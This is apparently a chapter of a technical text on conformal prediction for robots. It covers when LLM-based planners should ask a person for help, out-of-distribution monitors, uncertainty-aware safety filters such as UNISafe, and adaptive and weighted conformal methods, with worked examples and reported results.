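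Replacing sets with ranges saves computation but can make the results less precise. SmartLabel does this for part of its reasoning, turning the prediction set {0, 8} into the range from 0 to 8, which includes values that the set excluded, such as 3.

Sets can also grow when a chain of rules doesn't record which inputs each conclusion depends on. Suppose clear(top-shelf) is undecided. Under one rule, the robot can place the milk if the shelf is clear, and under another, it must move something first if the shelf isn't clear. Each conclusion is undecided, but exactly one of them is true. If a third rule receives the two sets separately, it has to allow for both being false, and the robot may conclude that it has nothing to do. Barnaby and colleagues avoid this by storing each possible output with the network answers that led to it. They can then reject any combination that requires the same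 image to have two different labels.

Some rules don't increase the uncertainty. If the door is closed, the shelf is unreachable whether or not the shelf is clear. But in the X-ray task, deduction from the fact sets gave prediction sets averaging 3.19 severity levels, almost twice the 1.63 from calibrating severity directly. The extra levels raised coverage to 98%, above the 90% target.

Calibrating each conclusion directly would keep its set small, but every new set adds to the total permitted error. If one set for the facts and ten for conclusions may each miss 5% of the time, all eleven are guaranteed to be right together only 45% of the time. A designer can avoid much of this added error by calibrating only the few conclusions that decide what the robot does next, such as whether it can safely put the milk on the shelf.

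## When should a robot ask for help instead of acting on a plan?

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot may recognise both bowls perfectly and still not know which one the person means. It can find out by asking the person, but not by looking at the counter again.

Robots often use a large language model (LLM) to turn an instruction into the next step of a plan. If an instruction doesn't make clear which of several bowls is meant, the LLM may still confidently name one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a method that applies conformal prediction to the possible next steps to decide when the robot should ask for help instead of acting.

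### How KnowNo decides

1. The LLM reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The LLM answers this multiple-choice question, and the program records the probability of each letter. The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor score because it depends on the sentence's length.
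3. Conformal prediction keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. The cut-off comes from 400 example scenarios in which someone has labelled the right option.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

With hypothetical probabilities and a cut-off of 15%, the two bowls would lead to a question:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
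|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 52% | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 31% | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 8% | no |
| Open the drawer | 4% | no |
| An option not listed here | 5% | no |

If the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it, the robot takes a wrong step only when the right option is missing from the set. A coverage target of 85% is therefore also a target for how often the robot takes the right step.

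### From one step to a whole task

A guarantee for single steps isn't enough for a long task, because errors accumulate over the steps as they do over the facts in a scene. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. Someone labels the right option at every step of each example task, and the method keeps the lowest probability that the LLM gave to any of them:

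$$\hat{f}(\text{task}) = \min_t \hat{f}(x^t)_{y^t}$$

Here $x^t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $y^t$ is the right option at that step. If the right options had probabilities of 90%, 40% and 80%, the task's score is 40%, the lowest of the three. As with the worst-error score for a semantic map, the guarantee covers all the steps together. The robot can still apply the cut-off one step at a time, without knowing what comes later.

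The example tasks assume that the robot has done everything right so far. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the first wrong step already counts as a failure. But labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single steps.

### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google LLM from 2023. One robot sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%, and another worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The face-value method in the table adds options, without calibration, until their total probability reaches a chosen level.

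| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Face value | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Face value | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for planning and asked less often than the face-value method. But the kitchen result doesn't show that it chose good moments to ask. If the robot had asked an open question in a random 67% of trials and always received the right answer, it would have had the right plan in $0.67 + 0.33 \times 0.62$, or 87%, of trials, the same as KnowNo. This comparison slightly favors random asking, because with KnowNo the person had to choose from the robot's list.

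The choice of LLM affects the number of questions more than the success rate. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still found the right plan in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them. A better LLM should need fewer questions to reach the same target, so the rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current models.

### Cutting needless questions

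A robot can also have a high success rate while asking bad questions. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, this is a success by KnowNo's measure as long as the person wanted one of the three.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to improve the LLM's reasoning before calibration. They gave the LLM 400 example tasks, along with the options that people considered valid, and had it explain why those options were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar examples and adds their explanations to the prompt. The LLM then explains which options fit the new instruction, and conformal prediction uses the probabilities the LLM gives after that explanation.

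They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks that emphasised safety, with a target of 85%:

| Method | Set contains the intended option | Asked | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

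The explanations removed most of the needless questions. But the conformal version was still wrong or overconfident in more than a fifth of the cases where it acted without asking, because the 85% target is an average over all tasks, including those where it asked.

The direct version, which skips conformal prediction and has the LLM list the valid options, did best on every measure of quality here. Liang and colleagues note that it has no guarantee, but a test on new tasks provides a different kind of guarantee. If the 200 test tasks are a random sample of what the robot will meet, and nobody tuned the method on them, seven failures imply with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 93%. Conformal prediction needs much the same assumption about the tasks. Its advantage is that the designer can choose the success rate in advance, but this matters little if the direct version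 already exceeds that rate.

### Asking another model first

A person doesn't have to answer every question. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, let a second LLM settle some of them. Their system translates instructions into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for requirements about what happens over time. LTL combines facts with ordinary logic and adds operators such as "always" ($\square$), "eventually" ($\lozenge$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$). For example, "never pick up crate 8" becomes

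$$\square\,\neg\,\text{pick-up(crate-8)}$$

Existing planners can find a plan that satisfies such a formula exactly, so the translation is where the errors enter. Small slips matter a lot. For the instruction "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the LLM put a bracket in the wrong place:

$$\lozenge(\text{monument-3} \wedge \text{photo}) \wedge \square\,\text{monument-3}$$

This requires the robot to be at the monument from the beginning. The correct formula has $\square\,\text{monument-3}$ inside the first bracket, so the robot has to stay there only after it arrives.

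The system builds the formula one symbol at a time. For each symbol, it prompts GPT-4o ten times, merges answers that mean the same thing, and scores each answer by its frequency. If several symbols pass the cut-off, DeepSeek v3 produces its own set, and the system keeps only the symbols in both sets. It asks the user for help only if several remain. For calibration, the score of an example is the lowest frequency that either model gave to any correct symbol.

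| Target | Success with second model | Instructions needing the user | Success without second model | Instructions needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

Each figure comes from ten rounds of 20 test instructions, so the small shortfalls could be due to chance. Using the second model eliminated nearly all the robot's questions and kept the success rate about the same.

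Robots in a team can also try to resolve doubts among themselves. If each robot has 20 possible actions, three robots have 8,000 joint choices and ten have about ten trillion. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn, so ten robots consider only 200 options per time step. Each robot's LLM receives the earlier choices and produces its own prediction set, so the user can tell which robot needs help. Calibration uses the lowest score across all robots and steps. Wang and colleagues report that this method needs less computation and fewer requests for help than versions of KnowNo that plan for the whole team at once, especially in large teams.

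When a robot in this system is uncertain, the team first chooses again in a different order and asks a person only if a set number of retries fails. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order also varies in the calibration data. But retrying until no robot is uncertain can lead the team to accept a confident but wrong choice. Suppose one order leaves a robot with two options, including the right one, and the next order leaves it with a single wrong option. A person would have picked the right option from the first set, but the team accepts the wrong one. With one retry, a permitted error rate of 10% could rise to as much as 20%.

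### Asking for directions

Following directions through a building also involves many dependent choices. At each point, the robot picks a neighbouring viewpoint or stops, and one wrong turn changes everything it sees afterwards. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, September 2026) shows that calibrating on individual steps despite this dependence can produce prediction sets that contain the right action less often than intended. For one navigation model, DUET, the sets contained the right action in 85.4% of steps when the target was 90%, and in only 60.8% when the target was 70%.

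Their method, episode-normalised conformal prediction, uses one score per route, taken from its worst step. It also adjusts for the model's confidence. If $s$ is the error score of an action, $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's favourite action and $\hat{q}$ is the calibrated threshold, the robot keeps the action when

$$s \le \hat{q}\,(2 - p_{\max})$$

The threshold is therefore up to twice as loose when no action clearly scores highest. With DUET, the share of covered steps rose to 96.5% for the 90% target, and the average set grew from 2.6 to 6.7 actions. For the 70% target, the share rose to 89.7% and the average set grew from 1.0 to 5.2 actions.

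The formal guarantee is stricter than these figures because it requires the right action to be in the set at every step of a route. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the guarantee held almost exactly. When Feliren and colleagues calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, coverage of whole routes fell below the target in all but one of the tested conditions.

They also simulated a robot that asks for help when its set is too large:

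| When DUET asks | Ask rate | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Additional questions help most when the robot rarely asks. Raising the ask rate from 0% to 6.4% added 5.7 percentage points of success, while raising it from 32.3% to 68.7% added only 7.7. The helper was a program that knew the map and the goal and never made a mistake, so a person choosing among 16 directions in an unfamiliar building would do worse.

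### When a question is the wrong remedy

A robot may also be uncertain because it can't see properly or because its model plans badly, and asking the user what they meant fixes neither problem. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores perception and decisions separately. Its tests use driving scenes and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small VLM from 2023. If the perception score is below 0.7, the robot takes another picture. The decision score estimates whether a plan obeys ten traffic rules written in temporal logic, such as "always wait if there is a pedestrian". If this score is below 0.7, the robot doesn't carry out the plan. A program that checks plans against the rules supplies the labels for calibration, so nobody has to label plans by hand.

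Bhatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the VLM on plans that passed the check, using only images with a good perception score. In 50 real scenes, the average probability of obeying all the rules rose from 31.6% to 95.9%. Fine-tuning without filtering the images gave 93.3%, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty accounted for only a small part of the gain. Four of the 50 plans still broke a rule. All four had a decision score below 0.7, so withholding plans below that threshold cut violations from 8% to 0%. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many good plans the threshold would also have blocked.

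They describe the perception score as a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of being right, but conformal prediction doesn't support this. Its guarantee requires choosing the error rate in advance, but they choose it after seeing the image, so that exactly one label remains. Suppose 97% of the calibration objects had an error below 0.6. An image that the model splits 60% to 40% between two labels would then get a score of 97%, even though it is one of the doubtful images.

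A robot may also understand the instruction and choose the right step but be unable to perform it. At the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy objected in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that methods like KnowNo assume the low-level policy (the program that moves the arm) can carry out whatever step the planner chooses. That assumption did not always hold in KnowNo's own kitchen test. The robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%, so about one correct plan in eight failed during execution.

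Their method starts from what the policy can actually do. The policy proposes ten possible movements, and a neural world model predicts a video of each outcome. Gemini 3 Flash describes the videos in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the right hole". Gemini 2.0 Flash then scores the descriptions against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction turns the scores into a set, which determines what the robot does:

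- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant and scores the movements again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct the movement by remote control, and later trains on the correction.

VLMs are often overconfident when scoring such options, so the method first has the VLM list what the user might want. Suppose the user says "the hole on my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements use the right-hand hole. If the VLM estimates a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 10% instead of almost zero.

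The table shows the success rates, with 20 trials per cell. The uncalibrated method picks the movement that looks best and never asks.

| Task | Instruction | Policy alone | Uncalibrated choice | Asks the user | Asks and retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Placing a cup | ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Inserting a block | clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
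| Inserting a block | ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Simulated nut on peg | clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Simulated nut on peg | ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |

Asking questions helped most when instructions were ambiguous, as expected. The small differences for clear instructions mean little, because a single trial changes the success rate by five percentage points. Retraining raised success in all six rows, which suggests that some of the remaining failures occurred because the policy couldn't yet make the necessary movements.

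Yuan and colleagues no longer need a policy that can do everything, but their guarantee holds only if the predicted videos and their descriptions are correct. They suggest that errors in the predicted contact between objects explain the lower success with the block and the nut.

### Missing options and wrong answers

Conformal prediction can only select from the options it is given. If an LLM proposes the right step in only 90% of tasks, no cut-off can give 95% coverage. KnowNo therefore adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", which counts as correct whenever the LLM's four proposals are all wrong. The coverage guarantee still holds, but in those cases the person has to work out the step unaided. Wang and colleagues instead score every action the robot can perform, which is practical only when there are few actions.

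Sundarsingh and colleagues give a correct symbol a frequency of zero if the LLM never produces it. With 200 calibration examples and a target of 99%, the method can tolerate one example with such a symbol. A second such example lowers the cut-off to zero, so the formal prediction set then includes every symbol the LLM could write.

Omitting the correct option is most dangerous when a single wrong one remains, because the robot then has no reason to ask for help. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested their translator on new kinds of task, such as relaying messages, without recalibrating it. Success fell to between 79.5% and 84.5%, but the system asked the user about only 3.5% to 6% of the instructions. Most errors occurred because the correct symbol was missing from at least one model's set.

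The guarantees also assume that people answer correctly. If a person answers 2% of questions wrongly and a task involves five questions, wrong answers could spoil up to 10% of tasks, and a guaranteed success rate of 85% would fall to 75%. A wrong answer also puts the robot in a situation that the calibration tasks don't cover, because they contain only correct decisions. The more a robot asks, the more its success depends on the person, and a robot that asked an open question at every step would have perfect coverage but the same error rate as the person.

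Some instructions have no single correct reading. In an example from Sundarsingh and colleagues, a robot must keep out of a region until it reaches a certain street, "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. "While" could mean that the delivery may begin at any time, or only after the robot has reached the street. They labelled the first reading as correct. If one person labels the calibration tasks and another uses the robot, the guarantee applies to the labeller's reading.

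### The price of a question

Whether to ask should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's preferred step is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, $c$ the cost of interrupting someone, and $h$ the chance that the person answers wrongly. Acting has an average cost of $(1-p)L$ and asking has an average cost of $c + hL$, so the robot should ask when

$$(1 - p - h)\,L > c$$

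Suppose a robot's preferred step has a 90% chance of being right, the person it could ask is wrong 2% of the time, and interrupting that person counts as a loss of 1. Asking then lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2%. If the mistake is bringing the wrong soda, with a loss of 5, asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.4, so the robot should act. If the mistake is putting a metal bowl in the microwave, with a loss of 500, asking reduces the expected loss by 40, so the robot should ask. KnowNo would treat the two cases alike because its cut-off depends only on the probabilities.

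It is hard to measure how much an interruption burdens a person, and the studies mostly count questions instead. Yuan and colleagues compare their method with remote control by measuring the share of a trial's time steps in which a person had to help. For placing the cup, this was 6% with their method, 10% when a person watched and stepped in as needed, and 16% when the robot asked a person to take over whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. But they count a question and its answer as one time step, although reading a question and replying takes a person much longer than steering the arm for one step.

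## How can a robot tell that it has left the conditions its models were calibrated for?

When Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the trees and the light around their mapping robot, its coverage fell by ten percentage points, and the robot had no way to detect the drop. Such a robot needs a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when conditions differ from those in the training or calibration data. An input unlike those data is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

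Conditions can change in at least three ways:

- **Changed inputs.** Fog, glare or a new camera alters the images, but the robot's actions work as before.
- **Changed dynamics.** The images look normal, but actions have different results, as when a robot slides on a wet floor.
- **A missing concept.** Something matters to the task, but the symbolic model has no predicate for it. If no predicate describes a cracked shelf, a robot can ground clear(top-shelf) correctly and still break the shelf with the milk.

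### Why confidence can stay high

If the training images contain no fog, training never penalises a network for being confident in it.

A wet floor may look like a dry one, so a VLM's confidence may not drop. Models that predict an action's effects can be just as confident, because they all learned from dry floors. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that when Dreamer, a widely used neural world model, predicts many steps ahead, its predictions drift towards situations that are common in the training data. Uncertainty estimates shrink there, even as the predictions move further from what would really happen.

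When a robot's model lacks a concept, the robot can perceive everything it was built to recognise correctly and still act wrongly. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) gives the example of a stop sign printed on a billboard. The detector recognises the sign correctly, but the car shouldn't stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that better perception alone can't remove this kind of uncertainty.

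### What the detectors measure

| Detector | What it compares | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | The new image's features with those of training images | A wet floor that looks dry |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several networks' predictions with each other | Errors that all the networks share |
| Reconstruction error | The image with a compressed and rebuilt copy | Unfamiliar images that are easy to rebuild, such as smooth fog |
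| Prediction error | The predicted next observation with the real one | Anything that hasn't yet affected an observation |
| VLM judgement | The scene with general knowledge | Oddities that the VLM misses or notices too late |

A vision-language model (VLM) can recognise that a sign on a billboard is odd without having seen that billboard before. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes running a VLM alongside the normal driving software. The VLM labels the scene "normal" or "anomaly" once or twice a second and hands control to a fail-safe system if it is confident that something is wrong. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 to 14 m between these checks. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) found that VLMs used with prompting alone often missed critical anomalies and raised false alarms, and that large commercial models were too slow. *Action-Conditioned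 VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* has the VLM infer what the scene requires the car to do and compares that with the car's motion. This check is more relevant because an odd billboard matters only if the car reacts to it.

The first four detectors produce a score, which needs a cut-off. A conformal p-value supplies one by ranking the new score $s$ among $n$ scores from familiar cases:

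$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If two of 99 familiar images score at least as high as the new one, then $p$ is 3%. An alarm at $p \le 1\%$ goes off for at most 1% of images that are exchangeable with the familiar ones. This limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector catches unfamiliar images. A detector that assigned random scores would have the same false-alarm rate and would catch about 1% of foggy images.

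Researchers therefore also measure how many unfamiliar cases a detector catches. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unfamiliar cases that cause an alarm and the share of familiar cases that don't. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible alarm cut-offs, so researchers don't have to choose one. Both measures depend on the test cases, so a detector that scores well on heavy snow may still miss a slightly dirty lens.

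### Six false alarms a minute

At 10 frames a second, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame raises about six false alarms a minute, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. Averaging one per shift would require a rate of about 1 in 288,000 frames. A conformal p-value that small would require about 288,000 calibration frames.

Monitors can reduce false alarms by combining frames, for example by requiring three alarms in a row. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, however, so a reflection that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two. False alarms will therefore be more frequent than the one in about 28 hours expected if errors in different frames were independent. Waiting for the third frame also delays the response, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 20 cm between the first frame and the third.

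A running total can catch small changes that persist:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

The total $C_t$ grows while the scores $s_t$ stay above a reference level $k$ and shrinks back to zero when they fall below it. A slightly dirty lens can therefore cause an alarm after a few seconds, although no single frame looks unusual.

Engineers can also calibrate on the highest score in each run, as Sundarsingh and colleagues did with map errors. A 1% false-alarm rate then means that one familiar run in a hundred triggers an alarm, regardless of how many frames it contains. But one noisy frame can push the threshold so high that the monitor misses real problems.

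### UNISafe: avoiding unfamiliar states

An alarm is most useful while the robot can still avoid the problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter designed to steer robots away from situations where their predictions are unreliable. A safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous.

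UNISafe uses a neural world model, which represents the scene in a compressed form called a latent state. Such a model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in situations its training data doesn't cover. In one example, a simulated car drove into a region missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

To detect such predictions, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks to predict the next latent state. Each predicts a probability distribution $f_k$, and UNISafe measures their disagreement as

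$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k)$$

where $H$ is a measure of entropy. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the uncertainty is aleatoric, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each network confidently predicts something different, $u$ is large, which indicates epistemic uncertainty.

The alarm threshold $\epsilon$ comes from conformal prediction on familiar runs. For the block task described below, Seo and colleagues took 100 runs, found for each run the level that 5% of its steps exceed, and set the threshold so that about 95% of runs have a level below it. They found that using each run's highest value instead made the detector miss too many unfamiliar steps.

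UNISafe then treats unfamiliar states as failures. It gives each state a safety margin, which is negative if the state is a known failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold:

$$\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $z$ is the latent state and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the proposed action would bring this estimate too close to zero, UNISafe substitutes a safer action, so the robot can turn away before it reaches an unfamiliar state.

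**The simulated car.** The first task used a Dubins car, which moves at a constant speed and can only steer. In one test, the training data contained 1,000 safe runs and none that entered the failure region. Seo and colleagues trained filters with several uncertainty scores and compared their judgements with the correct answers:

| Uncertainty score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected | Balanced accuracy |
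|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's disagreement score | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Variance without separating noise | 88% | 97% | 93% |
| Largest predicted noise | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 98% | 87% | 92% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 99% | 56% | 77% |

A detector should consider the action as well as the state, because after an unfamiliar action the world model may predict a state that looks completely normal (last row).

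In another test, the training data included 50 random runs, some of which ended in failure. The main baseline, LatentSafe, a similar filter that avoids only known failures, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. But over all starting positions, LatentSafe did slightly better (98% versus 97%), so UNISafe's advantage was limited to the difficult cases.

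**Pulling out a block.** In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
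| UNISafe with rarity as its score | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with variance as its score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

CQL and COMBO, which make the value estimates pessimistic without measuring uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41% of runs. With UNISafe, the robot failed half as often as it did without a filter. UNISafe's success rate was almost the same as that of the filter trained on successful runs, so it mostly turned that filter's failures into timeouts, which is still an improvement if a fallen block is worse than a delay. In a harder version with varied block sizes, weights and friction, UNISafe reduced failures from 52% to 22%.

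In the third task, a real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 runs, of which 90 were failures. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe. Because every replayed run had originally failed, the test doesn't show how often UNISafe would cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

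UNISafe also stops the robot if even the safest available action leads to high disagreement. In demonstrations, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour and stopped when the scene looked very different. Seo and colleagues don't report how often the decision to stop or continue was correct.

The conformal guarantee limits only false alarms in familiar conditions, and the limit is loose. For Jenga, with cameras running at 15 frames a second, it allows one in ten runs in familiar conditions to exceed the threshold in more than 10% of steps, or over 90 times a minute. The robot can tolerate this because most alarms replace an action without stopping the task. There is no guarantee that the ensemble will detect an unfamiliar situation, and Seo and colleagues state that the filter can't ensure zero failures.

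### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, but the world model's prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

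The ensemble failed because it compares networks with each other, and all of them had learned from data at the normal speed. Prediction error instead compares the model's prediction with the next camera image. Cao and Bansal use it to build a safety filter. At each step, the filter considers every latent state within a certain distance of the prediction and bases its decision on the least safe one. The distance grows when recent predictions have been wrong, so the robot becomes more cautious.

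In a simulated task with a robot arm, by contrast, UNISafe was too cautious. It had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, but it often classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Failure rates alone can therefore mislead. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters more fairly by holding them to the same conformal bound on accepted failures and counting how many actions they refuse.

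Cao and Bansal also replayed runs in which a real arm threw a tomato from a dustpan towards a bin. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter prevented failure in twice as many runs as the best older method. However, the new filter becomes more cautious only after at least one bad prediction, which may be too late if the robot is handling a glass jar.

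### Which conformal guarantees survive?

A robot can break exchangeability through its own choices, even if nothing around it changes. Suppose ten shelves are all blocked, and each has a 5% chance of getting the wrong prediction set {clear}. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one shelf looks clear. A robot that uses any shelf that looks clear will then go to a shelf where the model is wrong. The 5% error rate was correct for a randomly chosen shelf, but this robot chooses a shelf because it looks clear.

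The steps of a run aren't exchangeable, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks. This works only while the robot behaves as it did during calibration. Cao and Bansal point out that a safety filter can itself break exchangeability by causing recovery movements that the calibration runs don't contain.

**Weighted conformal prediction** gives more weight to calibration cases that are common in the new conditions. The weight of an input is $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{cal}}(x)$, its probability in the new conditions divided by its probability during calibration. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

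$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration images have glare, but half of the images the robot sees at work do. Each calibration image with glare gets a weight of 5, and each of the others gets about 0.56. The prediction set then has its usual coverage in the new conditions, although the 100 weighted images are equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones.

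Weighting the calibration data works only if the weights are right and the relation between images and facts hasn't changed. It can correct for more glare, but not for a new floor on which the same image leads to a different outcome. If the calibration data contain no fog, the correct weight for a foggy image would be infinite, and the method would have to keep every possible answer.

**Adaptive conformal prediction** needs no weights. It changes its working error rate $\alpha_t$ after each prediction:

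$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. A correct set raises it by 0.5 points. After $T$ steps, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

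$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the starting rate. In this example, the bound is $19/T$, so it takes 1,900 steps to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. The bound holds for any sequence of data, including one that the robot's own actions produce. But it is an average over time, so the misses may all come in the one dangerous minute.

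The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction. A world model gets this feedback from the next image, but a robot that avoids a shelf because it might be blocked may never learn whether it was.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to a safety filter that switches to a backup policy sooner after its safety estimates prove too optimistic. Cao and Bansal found that this filter also missed the slippery zone. The filter measures its error by comparing two learned safety estimates, and both came from the same wrong world model.

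Cao and Bansal's guarantee is weak too. With the settings from their simulated arm, it still holds if the true prediction error exceeds the allowed distance in up to 40% of the steps in a 170-step run. It also requires the run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

**Conformal Decision Theory** controls the consequences of decisions directly, without building prediction sets. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the robot a setting $\lambda_t$ that ranges from cautious to aggressive. After each decision, the robot observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

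$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

A loss above the target $\varepsilon$ makes the robot more cautious. The average loss after $t$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

provided that some setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ is cautious enough to keep the average loss at or below the target within $K$ steps, whatever happens. Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the robot is within a metre of a person, the target is 2%, and the numerator of the fraction is 30. The guarantee is then 7% after 600 steps and 2.5% after 6,000.

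This result also holds however the data change, and it depends only on prediction errors that affect the robot's decisions. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on recordings of pedestrians, adjusting how strongly a simulated robot avoided people. The robot reached its goal faster than with a planner using adaptive conformal prediction. It avoided collisions if it adapted quickly enough, but collided with people when the learning rate was very low.

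The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. A robot could meet this by staying 2.3 m away 90% of the time and touching someone the rest of the time, so designers have to choose a loss that reflects the harm they want to avoid. The guarantee fails if no setting is safe, for example when a crowd surrounds the robot.

### Broken rules and failed actions

A symbolic model gives the robot another way to detect problems, because its rules describe what should be true. If one camera detects a carton on the counter while another detects the same carton in the fridge, at least one detection is wrong, however high their confidence scores are.

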